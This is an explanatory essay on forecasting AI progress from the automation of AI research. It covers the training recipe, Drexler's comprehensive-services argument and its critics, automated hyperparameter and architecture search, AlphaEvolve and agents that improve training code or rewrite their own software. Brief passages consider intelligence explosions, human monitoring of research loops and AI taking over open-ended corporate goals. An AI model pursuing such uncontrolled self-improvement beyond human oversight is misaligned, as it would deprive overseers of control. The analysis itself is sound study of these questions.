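# Forecasting AI Progress from the Automation of AI Research and Development

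## The four choices behind an AI system

AI research automation means AI systems doing, in part or in full, tasks that people used to do when developing AI. It ranges from a program that sorts good training data from bad to a system that would carry out all AI research unaided. Forecasters care about it because if better AI makes AI research faster, further improvements in AI should come sooner. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at the leading AI companies, and note that some observers take this as evidence that full automation is on the way. Judging that prediction requires some understanding of what AI research involves.

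### The recipe

Researchers choose a problem, define a search space and an objective, and apply an optimisation method to produce a system that performs the task. This description comes from AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's 2019 summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. The search space is the set of candidate solutions, the objective is the score used to compare them, and the optimisation method is the procedure for finding a high-scoring one.

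In current practice the candidates are nearly always versions of one model. A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an English sentence, into an output, such as a German one. Its weights are the adjustable numbers inside that function, and training is the process of adjusting them until the model scores well on the objective. The usual optimisation method is gradient descent. If $L(w)$ is the loss (an objective where lower is better) for weights $w$, the computer works out how $L$ would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it:

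$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A training run repeats this many thousands of times.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI, run it or carry out experiments. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* stresses the experiments as well as the large training runs. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmark scores on a single scale.

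### A translation system of 2018

In *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Ott, Edunov and colleagues trained a system at Facebook to translate English into German. They took the problem ready-made from WMT, a yearly machine-translation competition, which supplied 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences for training and a separate set of news sentences for testing. The score was BLEU, which measures how closely the machine's wording matches a human translator's. The test set and score were standard enough that the *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), a suite for comparing how fast computer systems train models, adopted them too.

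For the search space, the team chose the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers had introduced a year earlier in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Their version had six blocks to read the English, six to write the German, and 210 million weights. Every possible setting of those weights is a candidate translator. A Transformer with a seventh block for either task is outside the space, so training cannot find it. Virtually every entry in WMT's 2018 news task used the Transformer, according to *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019).

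The objective was a matter of prediction. Given an English sentence $x$ and the part of the human translation so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The loss is small when the fragment that the human translator actually used, $y_t$, gets a high probability:

$$L(w) = -\sum_t \log p_w(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The team softened this slightly by spreading a tenth of the target probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, a common way to reduce overconfidence. The loss is a stand-in for BLEU, which is itself a stand-in for good translation. Gradient descent needs a score that changes smoothly when a weight changes, and BLEU doesn't, because it depends on finished sentences. So people had to choose an objective the model could be trained on and trust that improving it would also improve the BLEU score.

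The optimisation method was Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The system reached 29.3 BLEU after 85 minutes on 128 graphics processors (GPUs). The original Transformer had reached 28.4 after three and a half days on eight GPUs.

People made all four choices here, largely copying two of them from the Google team. The training run set only the weights. Ott and colleagues themselves improved the optimisation method and the engineering around it. By using lower-precision arithmetic, larger batches of sentences per step and a higher learning rate, they cut the time to reach a given accuracy on a single eight-GPU machine from 1,429 minutes to 294.

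Even so, a model already did part of the work. The team wanted to add data from Paracrawl, an enormous and noisy collection of sentence pairs from the web. Simple rules cut it to 700 million pairs. The researchers then trained a translation model on clean news text, used it to score every remaining pair, and kept the 140 million that scored best. The loss is a sum over the training data, so the data are part of the objective. In 2018, then, one model was already helping to define the objective of another. People still chose the ratio of new data to old. They tried several and settled on one to one, and the score rose to 29.8.

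### A language model of 2026

The translation system does one job, but most large language models today are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Developers increasingly want these models to work as agents, which pursue a task over many steps, use tools such as a search engine, and react to what happens. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) records that by mid-2026 developers were testing their flagship models mainly on long tasks of this kind.

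Few companies publish how they build such a model, but the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) and releases their training data, code and logs. The largest has about 375 billion weights, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). The team built it by going through the recipe several times in a row, starting each stage from the weights that the previous one had produced.

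Pre-training comes first and uses most of the compute. The problem is to predict the next token in web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. This is of little use in itself, but it gives the model most of its knowledge and its command of language. The loss is the same as in the translation example, except that there is no English sentence to condition on. The optimiser is AdamW, a variant of Adam, and the run covered 15.1 trillion tokens. Mid-training then used the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected data and increased the length of text the model can handle from 8k to 512k tokens.

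A run of this size is too expensive to try several ways, so the team made its choices on small models and extrapolated. The best learning rate fell roughly with the square root of the number of weights, $\eta \propto N^{-1/2}$, and the team used that rule to guide the setting for the big run. The evidence on batch size was less clear. The team first aimed for about 67 million tokens per step, close to what the Chinese company DeepSeek had used for a similar model, then tested scaled-down versions on small models of three different widths. Halving the batch lowered the final training loss in all three. The team chose the smaller batch even though the gain was much smaller on held-out text, where one of the three models did worse. Much of AI research involves similar judgement calls, based on noisy evidence from experiments that somebody had to think of running.

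Then comes reinforcement learning, where the objective changes in kind. The team trained separate copies of the model for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including knowing when to abstain). Each copy acts in an environment, for example a simulated user or a sealed-off computer, and a verifier, a program or model that checks results, scores the outcome. Training then looks for weights that raise the expected score:

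$$J(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_w}[R(\tau)]$$

where $\tau$ is one whole attempt at a task and $R(\tau)$ is the verifier's score for it. There is no human text to imitate at this stage. The model's own attempts are the training data, so each change to the weights also changes the data for the next step. The team afterwards merged the copies into one model by combining their weights, tested the result, found gaps (unfamiliar formats in the software that runs agents, for instance) and patched them with a last round of training on demonstrations.

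People chose the problems, the network design, the verifiers and the optimiser. The training runs set the weights and, during reinforcement learning, generated their own examples. Weston and Foerster (2025) make the same division in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, where they sort training methods by what the machine can alter. In their classification, ordinary pre-training changes only the weights, while reinforcement learning with checkable rewards changes the weights and the training data. In both cases the objective, the architecture and the code stay fixed. The division is a little less clear for the K2 Team's pre-training data, because about 10 trillion tokens are synthetic text generated by software pipelines that people designed.

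### What the recipe leaves out

AI research also involves work outside the four choices, such as finding the bug that crashed a run. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tries to list all of the work. Modeled on the US government's database of occupations, it divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks under six phases. The table shows roughly how the phases match the recipe. Its descriptions of the phases come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which uses the phases to classify how OpenAI's own researchers use AI.

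| Phase | What it covers | Where the recipe fits |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choice of problem |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Search space, objective and optimisation method, as ideas |
| Build | Code and datasets | The same three, as working software and data |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | The optimisation method at work |
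| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside research | No counterpart |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | No counterpart |

The recipe's most serious omission is analysis. The K2 Team added its last round of training only because someone had examined the merged model and found where it failed, and it chose its batch size from the results of a handful of small experiments. The recipe describes a single pass, but researchers make many and use analysis to decide what to change between them.

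The running phase also involves more work than the word "optimisation" suggests. Epoch AI splits it into monitoring runs and catching problems, keeping large clusters of machines working, and keeping the service to users reliable. Ordinary software automates some of this work. For example, the K2 Team has a monitor that restarts a training run, or rolls it back to an earlier state, when the loss behaves abnormally.

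Epoch AI rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). A 3 means AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and a 4 means it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. It also concedes a deeper limitation, which is that the tasks are based on how people do research now. AI systems might not need to write each other memos, and they might make progress using methods that no human team uses, so the list could miss important work.

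### The forecasting question

Drexler's 2019 report argued that each of these choices and phases is itself a task AI could automate, so as AI takes them over one after another, its progress could speed up further progress. Most forecasts since then have addressed this possibility indirectly. As Epoch AI points out, they extend a trend in something easy to measure, such as compute or the length of tasks AI can complete, to the point where research automation supposedly arrives.

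Much of the confusion in this area comes from conflating several quantities, including the share of tasks automated and the research speed-up. The share is the fraction of tasks on a list that AI has automated, so it depends on how finely the list divides the work and on whether a task counts at a rating of 4 or only at 5. The research speed-up is the factor by which AI assistance raises research output with the same staff and compute. A large share can go with a small speed-up. If AI took over thirty of sixty tasks, but those thirty had filled only a tenth of researchers' time, the share would be 50% and the speed-up at most about 1.11, even if AI did those tasks instantly. OpenAI expects a similar gap in its own case. It warns that overall progress will probably lag behind its figures for AI use, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck and compute is limited.

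The capability growth rate is how fast some measure of model ability, such as a capability index, rises per year, whatever the cause. A company could raise it by buying more computers, without automating any research. When research does speed up, the capability growth rate may rise by a smaller factor. For example, an index might gain ten points a year, five from research and five from growing compute. If AI doubled research output, and the gains from research doubled with it (a generous assumption), the index would gain fifteen points a year, one and a half times as many as before.

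Automating a task does not always improve the model. Ott and colleagues used the same automated method to filter web data for English–German and English–French translation. The German score rose by half a point, but the French score fell from 43.2 to 42.1.

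## Drexler's argument from automated research to general capability

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, written between 2016 and 2018, Eric Drexler starts from how people produce AI systems and asks what happens as AI takes over that work. He thought this was a better starting point than the one most common at the time. People who worried about very advanced AI mostly pictured a single machine with its own goals that would become more capable by rewriting itself.

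Drexler (2019) summarized the argument in a few questions and answers in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico. He described research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate". Automating them, he argued, leads first to recursive improvement, in which each round of better technology helps to produce the next, and then to AI that can perform any task.

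### The three steps

The core of Drexler's report is a short deduction:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The AI research tasks that AI does not yet perform are human tasks.
3. Therefore, advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all AI research tasks, bit by bit.

The argument is valid, since anything true of every human task is true of the tasks AI researchers do. Any problem would be in the premises or in what the conclusion amounts to.

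Drexler assumes that AI can take over all human tasks. He introduces this premise with the words "by hypothesis", for readers who already "take advanced AI seriously". The argument is therefore about consistency. Anyone who expects AI to drive, diagnose and write novels as well as people do needs a special reason to exempt AI research, and it's hard to think of a good one. But someone who doubts that AI will ever invent a fundamentally new kind of network rejects the premise, so the deduction gives them no reason to change their mind. As separate evidence, Drexler points out that by 2017 programs were already searching for good training settings, network designs and variants of gradient descent. This shows that AI could do some research tasks, but it is weak evidence that AI could do all of them, since people had defined the space that each program searched.

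There are two complications with the claim that the remaining research tasks are human tasks, although it looks true by definition. First, the list of tasks changes. Once AI writes code, somebody has to check it, which is a new task. Drexler could answer that checking is a human task too, so AI will eventually take it over, but automation then has to catch up with a list that is still growing. Second, much of the time in AI research isn't spent on human tasks. A faster researcher could not have made the computers finish the K2 Team's pre-training run any sooner. Automating every human task leaves that wait in place, unless the automated researchers find a way to manage with fewer or shorter runs.

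The conclusion also joins two things that can come apart. Suppose a task takes a researcher ten hours, and AI reduces it to one hour of checking. The task now goes ten times faster, but a person is still in the loop, and better AI can't push the factor past ten until it makes the checking quicker or unnecessary. Speeding up every task is therefore compatible with people setting the pace indefinitely. Drexler calls the end state "asymptotically" recursive, a term from mathematics for getting ever closer to a limit without necessarily reaching it. He expects that automation could raise the yield of AI progress per unit of human effort without obvious bound. But this yield is a ratio:

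$$\text{yield} = \frac{\text{AI progress per year}}{\text{human effort per year}}$$

A laboratory that made the same progress with a tenth of the staff would have ten times the yield per person, but its research would not be any faster. Drexler clearly expects faster progress too, but that requires the further assumption that the freed staff, or the AI itself, will get more research done than before.

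### No dates and no order

Drexler's argument assumes nothing about how fast AI takes over research tasks or in what order. He presents this as a strength, but it is a serious gap for a forecaster, to whom the order matters as much as the speed. If AI research turned out to be the last kind of work that AI could do, all three steps of the argument would still hold, but the boost to research would arrive when AI could already do nearly everything else.

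So the feedback changes a forecast only if AI takes over research fairly early or partial automation speeds up research a lot. Drexler emphasizes partial automation. Much of AI research consists of trying out new components, such as a different loss function or training method, to see whether they work well with the rest of the system. He thinks this work can be routine and still important, so even narrow automated search could greatly speed up the testing of people's ideas. In his view, thinking only about full automation distracts from how partial automation can speed up automation itself.

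Drexler also argues that people can guide and monitor the research loop without slowing it down, at least in basic research on algorithms and training methods, which need not affect the outside world directly. Guidance means setting objectives and judging results. Monitoring means watching, for example, how a system uses its resources, in order to step in if something looks unsafe. He says both can go on alongside the research, unlike participation, in which a person acts inside the research process and may delay it.

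In practice, guidance can be hard to separate from steps that research must wait for. Judging results counts as guidance under Drexler's definition, but the K2 Team's judgment of its merged model determined what training came next, so the next step had to wait for it. Guidance avoids delaying research only if useful work can continue before the judgment is made.

### A service that builds services

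Drexler claims that automated research would not only be faster but would also amount to general intelligence. This claim depends on the idea of an AI service, a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. His favourite example is translation, where the task ends once the system has produced the translated text. A translation service could be superhuman and draw on deep knowledge of history or chemistry while doing nothing except translate.

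Drexler argues that a collection of such services could perform any task, even though no single service could, if it could develop a new service for any request. There will always be some task for which nobody has built a service, but building one is also a task. It involves interpreting a request, asking for clarification, suggesting a design, developing and testing the system, monitoring it in use, and upgrading it in response to feedback. If an archive wanted to transcribe ships' logs in an obscure dialect, for example, the development services would ask how accurate the text must be, choose an existing handwriting reader, train whatever is missing on sample pages, test the result and deliver it. Drexler therefore calls the whole collection "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS). On the slides, he says that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in artificial general intelligence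 (AGI), the usual name for AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

Drexler's argument relies on separating the ability to learn from the ability to perform. He imagines a brilliant scientist who takes a drug that blocks new long-term memories. The scientist can no longer learn but can still solve hard problems, and we would still call them intelligent. This separation is ordinary in AI. The translator that Ott and colleagues trained in 2018 had fixed weights when they tested it. Only the training software used gradient descent. So some systems can have the ability to acquire new skills while others have the skills themselves.

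But the collection of services is only as general as the service that develops new ones. If people still have to define the search space for each unfamiliar kind of task, the general intelligence belongs to the people and the services together, as in a good engineering firm. Partial automation may be enough to speed up research, but comprehensive services require something close to the full conclusion of the three steps, that AI can do all the research.

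### Recursive improvement without a self-improving machine

The idea of feedback is much older than the report. In 1966, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" in which AI progress keeps accelerating because better AI helps build better AI. Later discussion, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, focused on a single agent improving itself.

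Drexler argues that AI can feed back into its own development without an agent that improves itself. For example, one team might find a better training algorithm, a second might use it to train a model that writes code, and a third might use that model to build software for testing new network designs. AI technology would have improved with the help of its own products, though no program had modified itself. Drexler therefore calls this recursive *technology* improvement. He had taken a similar position on nanotechnology. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, points out that Drexler came to advocate precise manufacturing over machines that copy themselves.

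| | One self-modifying agent | Drexler's services |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ability to do AI research sits | Inside the agent | Across many separate systems |
| What improves | The agent itself | A shared stock of algorithms, tools and components |
| What users receive | The agent | Stable products that developers test before release |
| How it starts | With a conceptual breakthrough | With the gradual automation of existing research |

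Drexler's best reason for expecting AI services to come first is the order in which abilities would develop. A machine that can improve itself can, by definition, do AI development. Weaker versions would come earlier, and developers would know how to train and use them. They would naturally apply them to ordinary development tasks, so research would already be speeding up before anyone had a self-improving agent with broad superhuman abilities. The argument is convincing if progress is gradual, but less so if the ability to do research arrives all at once.

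Drexler adds that putting everything inside one agent makes the engineering harder, because the agent must perform all the same research tasks and its builders must also integrate them tightly and make the whole system act autonomously. He also sees little demand for such an agent, since customers want a car driven or a theorem proved, and a service can do that. He concedes that people will probably build AGI agents anyway unless someone actively prevents it, because so many dream of doing so, and that powerful AI-building services would make it easier.

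Even so, Drexler writes that AI development could reach a pace with "no obvious limits", and he calls research automation the most direct path to an intelligence explosion.

### What the report predicts

Several claims in *Reframing Superintelligence* are specific enough to compare with later events:

1. AI takes over AI research gradually, as a continuation of existing trends, without needing a technological discontinuity.
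2. People go on defining new search spaces, constructing tasks, and supplying fundamental innovations in network design and optimisation "for some time to come".
3. Even narrow automated search greatly speeds up the building and testing of human ideas.
4. The work of human developers shifts from technical implementation towards describing tasks and evaluating performance.
5. AI research automation is a leading indicator of faster progress in the technology.
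6. Broad capabilities come from combining many specialised systems, and high-level services arrive before AGI agents.
7. Finished systems stay separate from the process that develops them, which improves them centrally using experience from many copies.
8. Familiar problems, such as failures, abuse and economic disruption, arrive sooner than people expect.

Some of Drexler's predictions are much easier to test than others. "For some time to come" has no end date. He would have been wrong if AI had started inventing its own search spaces in 2020, but it's unclear whether he would be right if it started in 2030. "Greatly" is just as vague because it gives no amount.

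The claim that research automation is a leading indicator of AI progress is the most useful one for a forecaster, and also the hardest to establish. Building permits are a leading indicator of construction because builders get the permit before they start work. Research automation would likewise have to rise before AI progress speeds up, early enough to give some warning and without too many false alarms. Checking this requires measuring automation and progress separately and allowing for any growth in compute over the same period.

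### Do the tasks come apart?

Drexler's critics in 2019 mostly accepted that AI would speed up AI research, but they doubted that the result would look like a collection of services. In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo (2019) was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services could replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single superhuman AGI exists, but he doubted whether services would remain competitive after that.

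Ngo's main objection is that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. To write his own post, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide background, and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and another write the essay. He accepted that AI could have parts, as brains do, but argued that parts shaped freely by training will outcompete parts whose jobs people have specified or can even understand.

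Rohin Shah reached a similar view from the history of deep learning. In end-to-end training, one network learns to turn raw input into final output, and gradient descent adjusts every part of it to improve the result. Otherwise, engineers build the stages separately and decide what each passes to the next. In his summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Shah drew the lesson from computer vision and language processing that end-to-end training performs better where it is possible. He expected services to come first because structured systems need less compute, but he expected integrated systems to gradually replace them as compute, data and model size grew.

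Drexler replied in emails that Shah posted beneath the summary. He argued that a single agent seems simpler and better integrated than separate services only because its workings are hidden. Whatever mechanism connects the agent's skills could presumably connect separate services too, for instance by letting them exchange learned lists of numbers that people can't read, or by training them jointly. He added that a broad set of tasks contains many different paths from input to output, so it makes little sense to talk of training them all "end to end". He thought skills like organic synthesis and ancient Greek should have few direct links. Shah suspected that the links look sparse because human minds are limited, but admitted not knowing how to argue the point further.

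The reply about hidden mechanisms is a large concession. If services may train jointly and exchange unreadable signals, the collection starts to look like one system with parts, and it becomes hard to say what evidence would count against Drexler. The claim about sparse links is more useful because evidence could show it to be wrong. One commenter suggested joining the inner layers of two networks, one that plays Mario and one that translates Greek, to see whether training strengthens the connections. More generally, if the links are sparse, training one model on many unrelated subjects should bring little advantage over training specialists. The later success of foundation models cast doubt on that prediction.

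### Would agents win anyway?

Even if tasks can be divided among separate services, Ngo saw reasons for those services to merge. People use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, it would probably be more efficient to build these once, in one system. It would be more efficient still if that system could learn a new task as quickly as a person can, because nobody would have to train a new service for it. Such a system would leave much less to do for the service-building service that is central to Drexler's account of generality.

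Something also has to choose and combine the services when an unfamiliar task comes up. Ngo thought this overseer would need to understand the world broadly and be able to follow complex plans over long periods, which makes it sound much like an agent. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, in which case the disagreement is again about how well tasks can be divided.

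Competition also encourages companies to replace human decision-makers with AI. Ngo gives the example of a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and may end up giving the AI an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. A research director who chooses experiments no better than the AI does would be in much the same position, so it is doubtful that human guidance of research would last just because it causes no delay.

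Drexler had argued that powerful services can come before AGI agents. In the discussion below Shah's summary, Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, pointed out that this doesn't mean agents will come much later. Dai asked why somebody couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give the pair access to the internet. Shah answered that existing methods produced systems that optimise over a limited period, and that nobody knew how to get very long-term planning out of them. Dai saw no reason why this should be harder to achieve than the other breakthroughs that comprehensive services would need. Shah agreed that this was an important point of disagreement, and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough that everyone should accept his position.

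Most of these objections don't undermine the three steps, because AI research would be automated whether one integrated agent or many separate services did it. They are a bigger problem for using rising automation as a leading indicator. If separate services take over research one task at a time, an outside observer can watch it happen. But a general agent that learns new jobs quickly could take over many tasks at once, and a forecaster who was waiting for automation to rise would get much less warning.

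## Automating the search space and the optimisation method

The best-known automated searches that Drexler cited as evidence date from 2017. Each automated a choice that people still made in 2018 for Ott and colleagues' translator.

### Settings and update rules

A hyperparameter is a setting that people choose before training starts, such as the learning rate or the batch size. The simplest way to automate this choice is random search, which trains a model with each of many random combinations of settings and keeps the best. Most combinations perform badly, so many versions of random search stop the weakest runs early and use the compute for the others.

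Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, also changes the settings during the run. It trains many copies of a model in parallel. At intervals, it replaces the weights and settings of a copy that is doing badly with those of one that is doing well, makes small random changes to the settings and continues training. The result is a trained model and a schedule for its settings, such as a learning rate that falls in a particular pattern. Nobody wrote the schedule in advance, though people still chose which settings could vary.

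In the same year, Irwan Bello and colleagues at Google automated part of the optimisation method itself. A network called a controller wrote update rules as short formulas, using a fixed list of ingredients such as the current gradient $g$, a running average of past gradients $m$, and the signs of both. Each formula then trained a small image classifier, and the classifier's accuracy went back to the controller as a reward. One of the rules that came out is PowerSign:

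$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, e^{\operatorname{sign}(g)\,\operatorname{sign}(m)} \, g$$

The step is about 2.7 times as long as in plain gradient descent if a weight's gradient points the same way as its recent average, and 2.7 times shorter if the two disagree. The rule was new and also worked on Google's translation system, but it rearranges quantities that human-designed optimisers already used. It didn't displace those optimisers, and in 2026 the K2 Team still trained its largest model with the human-designed AdamW.

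### Network designs

Barret Zoph and colleagues at Google used the same kind of controller to design networks. Their loop has four steps:

1. The controller proposes a design, written as a list of operations and connections.
2. The computer builds that network and trains it on the task.
3. The network's accuracy on held-out examples goes back to the controller as a score.
4. The controller's own weights shift so that it proposes designs like the high-scoring ones more often.

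The second step is a whole training run, so the method takes a great deal of computation. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) estimates that the first generation of searches took thousands of GPU-days. To reduce the computation, Zoph's team used small images to search for a small building block, or cell. They then stacked copies of the best cell into a network for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The network classified 82.7% of the photographs correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best human design, with 28% less computation.

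This looked like a machine beating people at network design, and many research groups followed with more elaborate controllers. Li and Talwalkar suspected that the controllers contributed little. They kept the search space of a leading method, replaced its search procedure with random search and early stopping, and compared the results on two standard tests. On a language-modelling test, random search reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 56.4, against 56.3 for ENAS, another leading method. On small photographs, its error rate was 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS. DARTS, the best method at the time, was still ahead, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested, because some of those had let random search try only a handful of designs. A second version of random search, in which all candidate designs share one set of weights, set a new record on the language test.

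A random draw from the search space was often good because people had excluded nearly everything that doesn't work before the search began. A random draw from all possible networks would almost certainly be useless. For the language test, a candidate was a cell with eight nodes, each applying one of four standard operations to the output of an earlier node. That allows more than a hundred million cells, but people had already decided that there would be a cell, that the network would repeat it, and which operations were worth including.

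The remaining differences between methods are also hard to trust. Li and Talwalkar got noticeably different results when they reran their own search with different random seeds, and they found that none of twelve recent architecture-search papers at the main conferences came with enough material to reproduce the work exactly. Meanwhile, people designed the Transformer, the most important new network architecture of 2017. It has no recurrent cell, so a search over recurrent cells could not have produced it.

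### Programs as the search space

These searches could find only what their notation could express. Bello's controller couldn't use an ingredient that wasn't on its list, and an architecture search couldn't add an operation outside its predefined set. Language models removed that restriction because they can write candidates as ordinary code. Any optimiser, network or training procedure that a computer can run is a program, so in principle the search space now includes all programs.

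The best-documented system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, built at Google DeepMind. It works as follows:

1. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its database, along with several other programs to serve as inspiration.
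3. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, and any background the user has provided.
4. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage of code to find and a passage to put in its place.
5. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program, beginning with cheap tests and going on to expensive ones only if the early scores are promising.
6. It stores the new program with its scores and returns to the second step.

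The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is quick, writes most of the edits, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes better ideas. A search needs thousands of model replies, compared with millions for FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that could change only a single short function. Because they needed fewer replies, Novikov and colleagues could use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate one candidate program.

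One AlphaEvolve result shows how much the search space has widened. Researchers gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that uses gradient descent to search for ways to multiply two 4×4 matrices with as few multiplications as possible. Over fifteen successive edits, AlphaEvolve replaced Adam with AdamW, changed the starting weights, added noise and new loss terms, and altered the hyperparameter ranges. In 2017 these changes would have been several separate research projects. The finished program found a method for complex numbers that uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969.

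Novikov and colleagues also tested whether the evolutionary search was needed. When they switched it off and repeatedly gave the model the original program, the results were clearly worse on both mathematical problems they tried. Results were also worse when they used only a small language model. Unlike in Li and Talwalkar's experiments, the search procedure mattered a good deal, and so did the quality of the model's proposals.

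A language model searches the space of possible programs unevenly, favouring code that resembles what it has seen. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) tested this by asking models to speed up kernels, small programs that carry out one heavily repeated operation on an AI chip. The experiments compared CUDA, a common language for such programs, with a much rarer notation, and standard problem sizes with unusual ones. Whether repeated attempts improved the code or made it worse depended on how well the model knew the language. Existing human code therefore still shapes which parts of the search space a model explores, even though people no longer set the boundaries of that space.

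### What AlphaEvolve gained at Google

Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to four parts of Google's own computing.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Baseline | Gain | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for splitting up matrix multiplications in Gemini's training | Rule designed by experts | Kernel 23% faster on average, total training time 1% shorter | Real chips, with half of the problem sizes held back for testing |
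| Rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Rule already in use | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide | Simulator, then measurements after release |
| Code that runs attention, the Transformer's central operation, for a widely used model | Code that a compiler had already optimised | 32% faster | Random inputs, then confirmation by experts |
| Arithmetic circuit in a future AI chip | Highly optimised design | Removes unnecessary bits | Verification by the chip's designers |

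The first row shows that a large improvement to one component can produce only a small improvement in the whole. If making the kernel 23% faster shortens training by only 1%, the kernel must have taken up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. The circuit improvement is smaller than it sounds, because other design software found the same simplification independently at a later stage.

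The data-centre gain is probably the most valuable, since 0.7% of Google's computers is a huge amount of hardware and the gain lasts as long as the rule is in use. AlphaEvolve also replaced months of engineering on the kernel with days of automated experiments. Even so, Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that improvements take months to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

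Google has since made the system a commercial product. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, report that the payments company Klarna doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. That is far more than the 1% gain at Google. The most likely reason is that Google's engineers had already spent years optimising Gemini's training, while most companies' pipelines have more room for improvement. If so, frontier developers, who matter most for forecasting, should expect smaller gains from the same tool.

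### Agents that improve training code

AlphaEvolve follows a fixed loop, but since 2025 researchers have also given general coding agents a training program, a goal and some computers, and let them decide what to try. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did this with code he had written to train a small language model. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that shortened training. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, they made training 11% faster. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

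The agent's changes were useful but modest. It found a missing multiplier that had left the model's attention too diffuse, a part of the network that lacked regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting), an attention window that was too narrow, and poor settings for AdamW. An expert had missed these problems in his own code, but none of the repairs is a new method. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) adds that Karpathy's experiment didn't separate changes to the architecture from ordinary tuning, so we can't tell from it how much the freedom to redesign the network helped. Li and Talwalkar's result is a reason to insist on separating the two.

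The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a tougher baseline. Contestants train a small language model to a set level of accuracy on eight GPUs as fast as they can. Between May 2024 and March 2026 the record fell from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half, and people set the great majority of the 77 records. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a version of the contest focused on the optimiser. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, using 8.7 days of agent time. The next best, Opus 5, closed 53.6% in 2.9 days, and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1% in about one day.

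These runs differ in length, so they don't give a clean ranking of the models. Fable 5's scores imply that it had closed only about 41% of the gap after the first 24 hours, so roughly half of its progress came later. Comparing the agents with the human record may also overstate their ability, because the models could have learned many of the published ideas behind it in training. Still, no agent in these runs passed the record, even though the task has quick experiments and a clear score, the conditions in which automated search should do best.

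Agents have had more trouble with training that involves messier decisions. *AutoTrainess* (2026) found that even powerful agents struggled to manage training tasks when they had only a command line. It packaged human researchers' good practice into tools for preparing data, training and evaluating. These tools raised scores by 3 to 8 points on part of a benchmark in which agents turn a raw model into a more useful one.

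### Agents that rewrite their own software

An agent consists of a language model and the software around it, including its prompts, tools and rules for when to use them. A coding agent can edit this software as it would any other program. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Nobody can supply such proofs for a practical agent, so current systems test each new version instead.

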